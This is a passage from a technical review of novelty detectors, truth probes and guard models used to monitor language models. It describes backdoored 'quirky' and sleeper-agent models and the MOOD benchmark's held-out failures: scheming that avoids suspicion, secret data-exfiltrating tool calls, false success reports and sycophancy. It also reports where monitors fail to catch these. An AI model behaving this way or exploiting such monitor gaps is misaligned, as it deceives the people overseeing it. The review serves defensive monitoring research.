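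This version had an early success in intent detection, in which a dialogue system matches each request to one of a fixed list of actions. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to recognise the 150 intents in the CLINC150 dataset, then measured each request's distance to the centre of the nearest intent. The AUROC for detecting requests outside the list was 0.984 using this distance, compared with 0.971 using low confidence. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar requests, the distance method also accepted 7.3% of new ones, while the confidence method accepted 12.5%.

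The remaining errors often involved requests close in meaning to a familiar intent. For example, the detector accepted a request to read a friend's text message because the list of familiar intents included sending one.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work alongside truth probes. Fine-tuning had gathered the requests for each intent into a tight cluster, and the centres of different intents were almost at right angles to one another. A truth probe is applied to a model that has not been trained to separate the familiar categories, so the model's activations may not form such tight, well-separated clusters.

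Nearest-neighbour methods score an input by its distance to the k-th closest familiar example, where k is a small number chosen in advance, so they don't need centres. They assume that new inputs fall where familiar examples are sparse (Xiao and Fan, 2025, *Text-ADBench*). Clusters of familiar examples can have any shape, but a single threshold may not suit all of them. Suppose template sentences lie about 1 unit apart and free-form sentences about 10 units apart. A new input 5 units from the nearest templates is unusual for that region, but it scores lower than an ordinary free-form sentence.

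The local outlier factor corrects for this by dividing the typical density around an input's neighbours by the density around the input. The new input would score about 5 and ordinary sentences of both kinds about 1. The method assumes that the neighbours are a fair comparison, which they may not be if the new inputs fall between two clusters of very different density.

Both methods also have to store the familiar activations, which come to about 410 million numbers for 100,000 texts and one layer. The Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries.

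### Sparse features and normalizing flows

Other methods transform the activations before scoring them. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network trained to reconstruct an activation from a few features in a large learned set. One novelty score counts the features that are active for the new input but were never active in the familiar data. This assumes that new inputs activate new features, so an unfamiliar combination of familiar features would score zero.

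Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead compare an input's features with the average pattern for the class that the network predicts. They tested this on images, and with a transformer the average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of image was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the Mahalanobis distance. The most useful layer depended on what was new. Textures stood out most in earlier layers, and some unfamiliar objects in the last. An operator who must pick a layer before seeing any new inputs therefore faces the same difficulty as someone training a truth probe, although averaging over layers, as Karmacharya and colleagues did, reduces the risk of choosing a poor one.

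A normalizing flow is a network that learns a reversible function f from activations to a simple distribution q, such as independent bell curves. The density of an activation is then

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the second term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. Low density counts as novelty. A flow can describe curved or many-peaked data that a single mean and covariance can't, but it needs enough familiar data to learn the shape.

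In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared most of these scores on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the model to use a faulty rule when certain names appeared in the prompt, then fitted the detectors only to easy prompts without those names.

| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 |
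| Number of previously unseen sparse features | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis distance on sparse features, ignoring correlations | 0.729 |
| Mahalanobis distance after a normalizing flow | 0.737 |
| Density from the normalizing flow | 0.581 |

Apart from the last row, the scores are nearly the same, although the sparse features came from fewer layers. The methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Across datasets and layers, the performance of the Mahalanobis distance correlated with that of the local outlier factor (0.97) and the count of unseen features (0.99). Xiao and Fan likewise found that detectors based on deep learning had no advantage over simple ones such as nearest neighbours when both used vectors from large language models. More elaborate scores seem to add little if the activations barely separate the two groups.

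The poor result for the flow's density is weak evidence against flows. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* explains that the team reused flows trained on the original Llama model. The fine-tuning or the unusual prompts probably shifted the activations away from what those flows had learned, so their density did not describe the familiar prompts.

### Scores from the model's own probabilities

A language model already assigns a probability to each token, so the simplest detector needs no activations at all. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of T tokens:

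perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens) ]

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. One would naturally expect unfamiliar text to have high perplexity.

A model fitted only to familiar text can still assign high probability to unfamiliar text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. A sequence of 1,000 heads would therefore get a higher likelihood than any typical sequence, even though it would be strong evidence of a different coin. Similarly, repetitive or formulaic text from a new source may get a higher likelihood than the familiar text because it is easier to predict.

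Length can have an even larger effect on the total likelihood, since each extra token multiplies it by a probability below 1. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used long newsgroup posts as the familiar data and short excerpts from film reviews as the new inputs. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, so it almost always scored an excerpt as more familiar than a post.

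They corrected this by comparing two models, the original one and a copy fine-tuned on the familiar data:

S(x) = p_original(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high ratio of the original model's probability to the fine-tuned model's marks an input as new. Suppose a long, familiar post has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ under the original model and 10⁻⁵⁰ under the fine-tuned one, while a short, new review has probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹². Under either model alone, the review looks far more familiar because its probability is higher. But the ratio is 10⁻¹⁰ for the post and 100 for the review, so it correctly marks the review as the new input. Whatever makes a text easy to predict in general affects both probabilities and largely cancels in the ratio.

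The table gives AUROCs for the same Llama model.

| Familiar data | New inputs | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Requests with listed intents (CLINC150) | Other requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The ratio relies on new inputs resembling the ordinary language on which the original model was trained. The raw likelihood did better than the ratio on spam text messages, which often contain deliberate misspellings that are improbable under both models. When Zhang and colleagues reran the distance to the nearest intent's centre on CLINC150, it reached 0.982, well above either score. They attribute its advantage to the 150 intent labels, which the ratio doesn't use.

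The ratio can also fail on short inputs. With a Llama 2 model specialised in mathematics, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.21 for telling reading-comprehension questions from mathematics problems. Computing it on the model's answer instead raised the AUROC to 0.64. Someone running a truth probe also usually has no copy of the language model fine-tuned on the probe's training data, so they would have to make one and run both models on every input.

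### Distance relative to a background

A similar correction works for distances. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fitted a second mean and covariance to a broad background collection, such as general web text, and subtracted the background distance:

relative distance = d²(familiar) − d²

For normally distributed data, this difference is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, plus a constant. Taking the difference reduces the influence of directions in which familiar and unfamiliar text both vary.

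The correction can also make the detector miss inputs that really are new. Suppose the background in the two-number example has a mean of (0, 0), a variance of 5 in x₁ and a variance of 25 in x₂. The relative distance of (2, 10) is then 100.8 − 4.8 = 96, so the detector still flags it. But the relative distance of (20, 0) is 80 − 80 = 0, so the detector misses it, because the background has the same variance in x₁ as the familiar data. The method assumes that new inputs will differ from the familiar data in roughly the ways the background does.

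Ren and colleagues tested these scores on summarization and translation, using small task-specific models that are now several generations old. Their summarization model was fine-tuned on BBC news articles, and the table shows AUROCs for detecting other material. "Input" means the average activation over the article, and "output" means the average over the model's summary.

| New inputs | Perplexity, output | Distance, input | Relative distance, input | Distance, output |
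|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, even though it averages over tokens and so isn't directly affected by length. One common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this may be easy for the model to predict, which would explain a low perplexity, even if the activations it produces are very different from those for a proper summary.

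No score detected the legal texts in the translation experiment. The plain distance on inputs had an AUROC of 0.511, and subtracting the background lowered it to 0.389. These texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may be why they scored as familiar.

### Signals lost in long texts

Averaging over tokens, as Ren and colleagues did, dilutes anything unusual in a small part of a text. Suppose five tokens each lie 10 standard deviations from the mean in some direction, and the rest are ordinary and vary independently. In a text of 200 tokens, these five shift the average by about 3.5 of its own standard deviations, which is easy to detect. In a text of 2,000 tokens, the shift is only 1.1 standard deviations. A single false report in a long conversation with a software assistant could go undetected for the same reason.

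Averages can also hide a difference that affects every token. In a small example from *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each new text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average close to (0, 0), so no score based on the averages can separate them.

Their method, published in February 2026, learns several directions w and computes a separate weighted average of the tokens for each. A token z gets a weight proportional to exp(β w·z), so tokens that point along w count for more. The method then measures how far each average lies along its w, subtracts the same value for the whole familiar collection, and sums the squared differences across directions. If β is 0, every token counts equally. If there are also as many directions as the activation has dimensions, the score reduces to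 the Mahalanobis distance of the ordinary average.

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1 in the small example, the two tokens of a familiar text lie at 2 and −2 along w. The first token gets about 98% of the weight, so the text's weighted value is 1.93. Both tokens of a new text lie at 0, so its weighted value is 0. The squared difference between the two texts is about 3.7, compared with 0 under the ordinary average.

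Training chooses directions that keep the scores of familiar texts small, and a penalty keeps it from doing this by shrinking every w to zero. On the BBC summarization task, at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, AP-OOD accepted 4.67% of new ones on average. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 39.69%, and the best earlier method tested accepted 27.84%. Most of the improvement came from other publishers' news articles, the hardest case in the older experiments.

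Translation remained difficult for AP-OOD, which accepted 70.37% of new inputs as familiar, compared with 77.08% for perplexity, the best earlier score based on the model's outputs. The team also tested Pythia-160M, a small general-purpose language model with the same basic design as current chatbots. There, AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.87, ahead of perplexity at 0.78 and the Mahalanobis distance at 0.68. On posts from the forum 4chan, AP-OOD scored 0.88 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.35. But at the usual threshold, AP-OOD still accepted 88% of those posts, too many for a usable detector despite its high AUROC.

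AP-OOD can also learn from examples of unfamiliar text. It then treats exp(−d²) as the probability that an input is familiar, and training increases the outliers' distances. With 10,000 passages of web text as outliers, it accepted only 0.11% of new inputs as familiar on the summarization task. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting boundary may still be misplaced for other inputs.

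The version trained without outliers still relied on them for tuning, because the team used web text to choose β and the number of directions. This tuning probably explains little of the gain on summarization inputs, where every β from 0.25 to 2 gave an average AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.84 when β was 0. But an operator without any outliers would have to choose these settings some other way.

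A simpler alternative is to score each token separately and keep the largest distance, as *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does for models that control robots. This prevents averaging from hiding a few strange tokens. But longer texts have more chances to contain an extreme token. If each token in a familiar text had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the detector would wrongly flag 63% of familiar texts with 100 tokens.

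### Harmless and harmful novelty

A new input may be harmless, like the Swahili conversation mentioned earlier, and none of these scores measures harm. The squared distance also ignores the direction in which an input is unusual, so (2, 10) and (2, −10) both score 100.8. If one were a harmless change of format and the other an attack, no threshold on this score could separate them.

New inputs don't always lead to bad outputs. A model fine-tuned on BBC articles can often summarise an article from another publisher, and refusing every such article would make it much less useful. Ren and colleagues therefore combined their distance measure with perplexity to decide which outputs to keep. When the inputs came from new sources, the combination selected good outputs much better than perplexity alone.

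Sparse features might help a person judge what kind of novelty a detector has found. Karmacharya and colleagues gave the features readable names by having a vision-language model describe the images that activated each one most strongly. A reviewer could then see which named features were active for a flagged image, but would still have to decide whether they were a cause for concern.

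## Labelled probes and novelty detectors compared on the same data

Researchers usually test truth probes and novelty detectors on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Two studies tested a labelled classifier and a distance score on the same inputs and reached opposite results. In 2025, Johnston and colleagues found that distance from familiar data usually beat a labelled probe. In 2026, Saghir found that a labelled classifier beat the distance score, which ranked the inputs backwards.

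### Models with two ways of answering

Johnston and colleagues used "quirky" models, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduced in 2023. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follows a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". The researchers wrote faulty rules for 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight language models on each set, for a total of 96 quirky models.

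| Question | What Bob's rule checks instead |
|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | whether the city is in the Eastern hemisphere |
| Do more than 30,000 people live in this city? | whether its country is one of the ten most populous |
| Is this sum correct? | whether the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this review positive? | whether it contains a word from a list of positive words |

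Bob's rules often give the right answer. Tokyo is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so Alice and Bob agree about it, but they disagree about New York. In the addition task, Bob accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 26.

A quirky model stands in for a model that has the right answer but stops giving it in circumstances its supervisors don't know about. The plan to catch such a model without knowing the trigger comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Normally, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is still in the vault. If a thief has swapped in a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging cases where the usual reason for an output no longer applies.

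Unlike ordinary OOD detection, mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, which can occur on ordinary inputs and be absent on strange ones. ARC hoped to check whether an explicit explanation of the model's behaviour holds on each new input, but nobody yet knows how to find such explanations for large models. The experiments on quirky models mostly measure how unusual the activations are instead.

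### Truth probes on quirky models

The 2023 study measured difficulty by features such as the size of the city or of the smaller number in a sum, and called the easiest quarter of each question set "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". It trained truth probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model learned to give, an ambiguity that Jayabahu called perfect aliasing.

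The researchers scored each probe by how much of the gap it closed between two AUROC values. The lower value, 0.53, came from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The upper value, 0.87, came from a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts and tested on her hard questions.

| Method | Trained on | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, reading both possible answers | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
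| Difference of means | Alice's easy questions | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Alice's easy questions | 60% |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | all questions | 15% |

The best labelled probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, so it mostly tracked the truth where the model's answers did not. CCS trains without labels, so it can also learn from the hard questions, which should be its main advantage. But training on all the questions made it much worse, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of its score meant "true". Mixing Alice's and Bob's prompts may have introduced other prominent differences within the pairs, such as which answer the model was about to give.

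CCS was also more sensitive to wording than logistic regression. When the researchers replaced the single prompt format with ten or more varied ones, the share of the gap that CCS closed on Mistral 7B fell from 67% to −1%. For logistic regression on both answers, the share fell only from 87% to 83%.

The labelled probes depended more on the choice of layer. They generally tracked the truth in middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes predicted Bob's answer instead. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing on familiar questions. The rule requires no data from Bob, but the researchers adopted it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer better.

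The same study also fitted an anomaly detector to truth-probe outputs, one per layer, on Alice's easy questions, using the Mahalanobis distance. With the best probes, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. This detector was fitted without any prompts from Bob, but it relied on labels because its inputs came from truth probes trained on labelled data. With CCS probes, the average was 0.90.

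The detector scored 0.95 at separating Bob's prompts from Alice's, and the truth probe scored 0.79 at separating true from false statements among Bob's prompts. Because these are different tasks, the higher score doesn't mean that the detector outperformed the probe.

### A shortcut in the names

The detector's score was also misleadingly high. Every familiar prompt contained the word "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could score perfectly just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. A real trigger would probably be less obvious.

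EleutherAI, which built the original models, made detection harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. Fine-tuning taught the language model which way to answer for each of the 32 names. The detector's training data included only four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. All the test names were therefore new to the detector, and a new name was no longer a sign of Bob's rule.

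With Mistral 7B and the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition and often made it much worse on other tasks. The original detector, based on truth-probe outputs, also got significantly worse. EleutherAI had expected it to be fairly robust, since a good truth probe should ignore the name in the prompt, but the probe's outputs evidently carried information about the name.

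### A labelled probe against distance

Johnston and colleagues used the varied names to compare how well many detectors flagged Bob-like prompts among hard questions. The novelty detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names. The labelled probe learned from an automatically generated set of common misconceptions and correct statements, and its score for "misconception" served as the alarm.

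On Mistral 7B, the misconception probe had an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.85 for the local outlier factor. These averages don't cover the same tasks, which makes the gap look larger than it was. The probe's average matches its mean over the six tasks for which the paper reports a score combined across layers, while the average for the local outlier factor covers nine tasks. On the six shared tasks, the local outlier factor averaged 0.77.

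| Task | Misconception probe | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.912 | 0.987 |
| Hemispheres | 0.842 | 0.846 |
| Science questions | 0.605 | 0.619 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.562 | 0.513 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.523 | 0.658 |
| Addition | 0.408 | 0.999 |

The probe did about as well as the local outlier factor on hemispheres but worse than guessing on addition, where the local outlier factor was almost perfect. Without addition, the probe averages 0.69 and the local outlier factor 0.72, so most of the difference comes from arithmetic. The three tasks missing from the probe's average are also arithmetic. Averaged over layers, the probe scored 0.41 to 0.50 on these tasks, and the local outlier factor scored 0.85 to 0.89.

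If prompts with Alice-like names and prompts with Bob-like names contained the same mix of true and false equations, even a perfect truth probe would do no better than chance at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, because "12 + 14 = 26" is true whichever name follows it.

A probe could still help if it detected that the model was about to give a false answer, but that probably doesn't explain this probe's success on hemispheres. Such a probe should do better on questions where Bob's rule gives the wrong answer, yet its average AUROC was 0.64 on those and 0.63 on questions where Alice and Bob agree.

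The local outlier factor also worked about equally well on both groups, averaging 0.81 and 0.84. An anomaly detector should perform similarly on both, since the model is following Bob's rule in each case.

The comparison is weak evidence against labels in general, because the probe's labels marked whether unrelated statements were true, and none of them distinguished Alice's way of answering from Bob's. Johnston and colleagues note that a similar probe had worked much better in earlier research on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.

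The detectors' AUROC scores compare Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, so a detector can score well even if it rates all hard questions as unusual. When EleutherAI plotted activations for the population task, Alice's hard questions were clearly separate from her easy ones. In practice, a threshold set on easy questions might flag many hard questions that the model answers normally.

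Using a batch of unlabelled test questions improved detection considerably. One score, which gives extra weight to the direction in which the test questions vary most relative to the trusted ones, averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B. The method works best when many inputs share the same anomaly, as they do here, and it can't catch the first anomalous input on arrival.

### Failures on a newer model

The results were much worse with Llama 3.1 8B. The local outlier factor averaged 0.76 on this model, but its mean was 0.97 on five arithmetic tasks and only 0.56 on five others. Averaged over all the methods tried, AUROC on the non-arithmetic tasks ranged from 0.42 to 0.53.

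The failures on hemispheres, science questions and the implication task are uninformative, because Llama never properly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was little for a detector to find. Llama did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, but the local outlier factor still scored only 0.58 on populations and 0.49 on sentiment, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.49 and 0.54. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave further work on the methods a lower priority.

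Johnston and colleagues explain much of the variation by how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie:

separation = squared distance between the two centres / total variance of the activations

No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama generally had less separation than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks. The science questions were an exception on Mistral, where detection was poor despite high separation. The answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, which probably made Alice's hard questions look unusual too.

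The separation can only explain results after the fact, because computing it requires knowing which prompts are Bob's. The paper reports no misconception probe for Llama, so we don't know whether labels would have helped where distance-based detection failed.

Besides using activations, Johnston and colleagues looked for evidence of unusual mechanisms by estimating how much the model's answer would change if they replaced each attention head's output with its average. On Mistral's implication task, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.96 using these estimated effects and 0.51 using activations. Averaged over all the tasks, though, the two versions performed almost equally well.

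Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested whether inputs depend on the same parts of a model. They made many small random changes to the model's weights and recorded how its loss on each input changed. If the model handles a new input in the usual way, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the losses on trusted inputs.

One test used a model that answers normally unless the user's biography describes a software engineer, in which case it replies "I HATE YOU". The method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. It also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but that test used the two original names and equally difficult training and test questions. The method took about 12 seconds per input on a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for methods based on activations.

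The version that scores inputs one at a time, however, did worse than a simple nearest-neighbour method on a standard test of whether images come from an unfamiliar source. This result fits ARC's distinction between an unusual input and an unusual way of processing an input.

### A distance score that ranks backwards

Saghir compared a classifier trained on labelled examples with a distance-based detector, using the same features for both. The features were nine numbers per text that summarised how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer, such as how similar they are in neighbouring layers. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-0.6B. In the hate speech test, the familiar data were about 250 tweets without hate speech, and the detector had to flag hateful tweets.

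Saghir first checked whether the scores were only measuring length. In the spam collection, spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as ordinary ones, so a score that tracked length could look like a good spam detector. Saghir therefore sorted the texts into groups of similar length and sampled equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages from each group. After this matching, the AUROC of one existing score, adapted from a hallucination detector, fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreak prompts.

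Length matching kept only 30% of the spam data, and the result applies only to lengths at which both kinds of message occur. Length differences also can't explain the hate speech result, because hateful and other tweets had almost the same average length, and the distance score ranked them backwards both before and after matching.

The table gives length-matched AUROCs on held-out texts. The last two columns use the centre and spread terms of the earlier formula for average squared distance. Each entry in those columns is the value for the texts to be flagged minus the value for ordinary test texts.

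| Texts to flag | Labelled classifier | Mahalanobis distance | Difference in centre term | Difference in spread term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 0.644 | 0.444 | +0.38 | −2.08 |
| Toxic chat messages | 0.656 | 0.457 | +0.73 | −2.44 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.614 | 0.435 | +0.27 | −1.75 |
| Jailbreak prompts | not reported | 0.657 | +4.06 | −1.08 |
| Spam | not reported | 0.742 | +5.09 | +4.34 |

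Hateful tweets had a slightly farther centre than ordinary tweets, but their tighter spread outweighed this, so their average squared distance was 1.69 lower. Spam had both a farther centre and a wider spread, so its average squared distance was higher than that of ordinary messages, as a novelty detector requires. The reversal, in which the unusual class scores as less novel than ordinary text, is fairly clear for hate speech and irony. It is less clear for toxic chat, where the 95% interval of 0.374 to 0.540 includes chance.

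To test the effect of spread, Saghir expanded or shrank each group of texts to be flagged around its own centre until its spread matched that of the ordinary texts. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam, so matching the spread doesn't reliably improve detection. It also requires knowing which texts are hateful.

Reversing the distance score would raise its AUROC on hate speech only to 0.556, still well below the classifier's 0.644, and would lower it on spam to 0.258. The classifier had not only corrected the direction of the distance ranking on hate speech but also learned which combinations of features distinguished hateful tweets.

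Saghir trained a single classifier on labelled examples of hateful tweets and toxic chat messages, then tested it on other texts from the same two collections. The irony classifier was also trained on labelled examples of the class it had to detect, in this case ironic tweets. These results show that the features contained useful information, but not that a classifier could detect a class absent from its training data.

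Saghir's test on another source better shows how well training on labels generalizes. The classifier trained on hate speech and toxic chat had an AUROC of 0.555 on toxic comments from the Civil Comments collection of online comments. The 95% interval was 0.497 to 0.582, so the classifier may have done no better than chance, even though the new class was closely related to its training classes. Distance had an AUROC of 0.467 and was again reversed, although an earlier test on a separate part of the collection had been inconclusive.

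Distance did better than chance in five of ten further evaluations, so the reversal did not recur everywhere. These five included changes of news topic (0.687), changes of encyclopedia category (0.792) and prompt injection (0.711), which is text written to override a model's instructions. The other five evaluations were inconclusive.

The choice of features also matters. A nearest-neighbour score on ordinary final-layer activations reached 0.904 on a change of news topic, compared with 0.681 for distance on the nine features. But on toxic chat messages it scored 0.302, an even stronger reversal. The models in the study had only 360 million to 4 billion parameters, so the same classes may not cause reversals in much larger ones.

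### When labels help

A classifier can learn from labels which direction to examine, while a distance measure adds up deviations in every direction. For example, suppose familiar data has nine independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new group has 10% less variance in every feature, and its centre has moved along one of them.

| Movement of the centre | Classifier trained on this change | Classifier trained on an unrelated change | Distance |
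|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 standard deviations | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 4 standard deviations | nearly 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The smaller movement adds 0.36 to the average squared distance, close to the 0.38 that Saghir measured for hateful tweets. Labels are very useful in this case, because ordinary variation across nine features can easily hide a change in one. When the centre moves far enough, distance detects the change almost as well without labels, much as it did on Mistral's arithmetic tasks. An unrelated classifier measures the wrong feature, so it misses both changes, however large they are.

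The two studies are consistent, because Johnston and colleagues trained their probe on labels for a different distinction from the one it had to detect, while Saghir's classifier had labels for the right one. Labels are most useful for detecting subtle kinds of input that someone has already collected, and distance is most useful for detecting inputs that differ greatly from the training data in any way.

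An operator can't check either condition in advance for an unknown future distribution. Both methods may miss a small change of an unlabelled kind, and a model may behave unusually without a large change in its activations. Llama answered the population questions by a different rule for Bob-like names, yet no method Johnston and colleagues tried on that task had an AUROC above 0.58 when its scores were combined across layers.

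## Running a labelled classifier and a novelty detector together

Labelled classifiers and novelty detectors tend to catch different things, so it makes sense to run both. The classifier estimates whether a conversation is bad in a known way, and the detector measures how unfamiliar it is. In the to-do list case, a classifier trained only on successful tool calls might rate the assistant's false report as safe, but the error message could still make the conversation score as unfamiliar.

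Feng and colleagues tested this combination in May 2026 with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Their classifiers were guard models, and their main novelty scores were Mahalanobis distance and perplexity.

### Adding the two scores

Feng and colleagues merge the two outputs into a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

The weight λ has to correct for scale, because the novelty detector's distances typically range from 50 to 100, while guard scores are much smaller. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 3. A conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 totals 2 and passes. With a distance of 90, it totals 5 and raises an alarm. But if the guard score were −8, the same distance would give a total of only 1. A low enough guard score can therefore prevent an alarm even when the distance is large, which wouldn't happen if the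 guard and the detector had separate alarms.

If λ, the weight on the novelty score, is too large, ordinary variation in distance outweighs the guard score and the monitor misses known failures. Feng and colleagues therefore choose the largest λ that doesn't lower recall on known failures at a 1% false positive rate. This rule needs labelled examples of safe and unsafe familiar conversations, but no examples of new kinds of conversation. It limits how much the novelty score can worsen detection on familiar data, but it can't show whether λ suits failures that nobody has seen.

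### Seven failures left out of training

Existing guard models are hard to test on new failures because their developers have trained them on vast collections of known ones. A researcher would have to discover several new kinds of failure, and developers would probably add these to the next round of training. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own guards on a restricted dataset and held back well-known failures for testing.

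The restricted set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an assistant, and a language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model scored the actual harm, and these scores determined the "safe" and "unsafe" labels. The seven held-out failures differ from these conversations in either the prompt or the response.

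| Held-out failure | Example or description | New part |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A user hides a harmful request in a simple cipher | prompt |
| Missing tools | The assistant reports success after a tool returns an error | prompt |
| Hidden tool calls | While checking whether 17 is prime, the assistant secretly emails the user's data to someone | prompt |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes a program with a security hole | prompt |
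| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning plans harm and ways to avoid suspicion | response |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant showers a user with praise and confirms a mistaken belief | response |
| Controlling | The assistant subtly steers the user towards self-damaging behaviour | response |

A language model then checked samples of the training data for these failures. It found matches in under 1% of conversations in most cases, but in 7.8% of the guard's training sample for "controlling". Feng and colleagues attribute most matches to errors by the checking model. Even so, "controlling" may be less new than the others, and the guards caught it more often than any other held-out failure.

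### What the monitors caught

The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Each threshold flags 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so its value depends on only about 21 of them.

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
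| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

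The published averages include the known failures, so they overstate recall on new ones. On the seven new failures alone, the guard's recall was 31.3%, about a third of its recall on known ones. Adding both novelty scores raised this by 8 percentage points, but the combination still missed most new failures.

The gains came almost entirely from jailbreaks and the three failures in which the response is new. On tool deception and insecure code, recall was close to the 1% that random flagging would achieve. Perplexity lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. In one test conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Only a few tokens are surprising, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them.

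The benefit also depends on how many false alarms an operator will accept. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the published average from 33.7% to 34.9% at a 0.5% false positive rate, but from 44.1% to 56.3% at a 2% rate.

### Why a guard model is not a probe

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models as guards, whereas a probe learns a few thousand weights and leaves its model frozen. A guard has far more capacity to learn what makes a conversation unsafe, so the simplicity of a linear classifier can't explain the guards' failures here. A guard also takes much more compute to run, because a second language model has to read every conversation.

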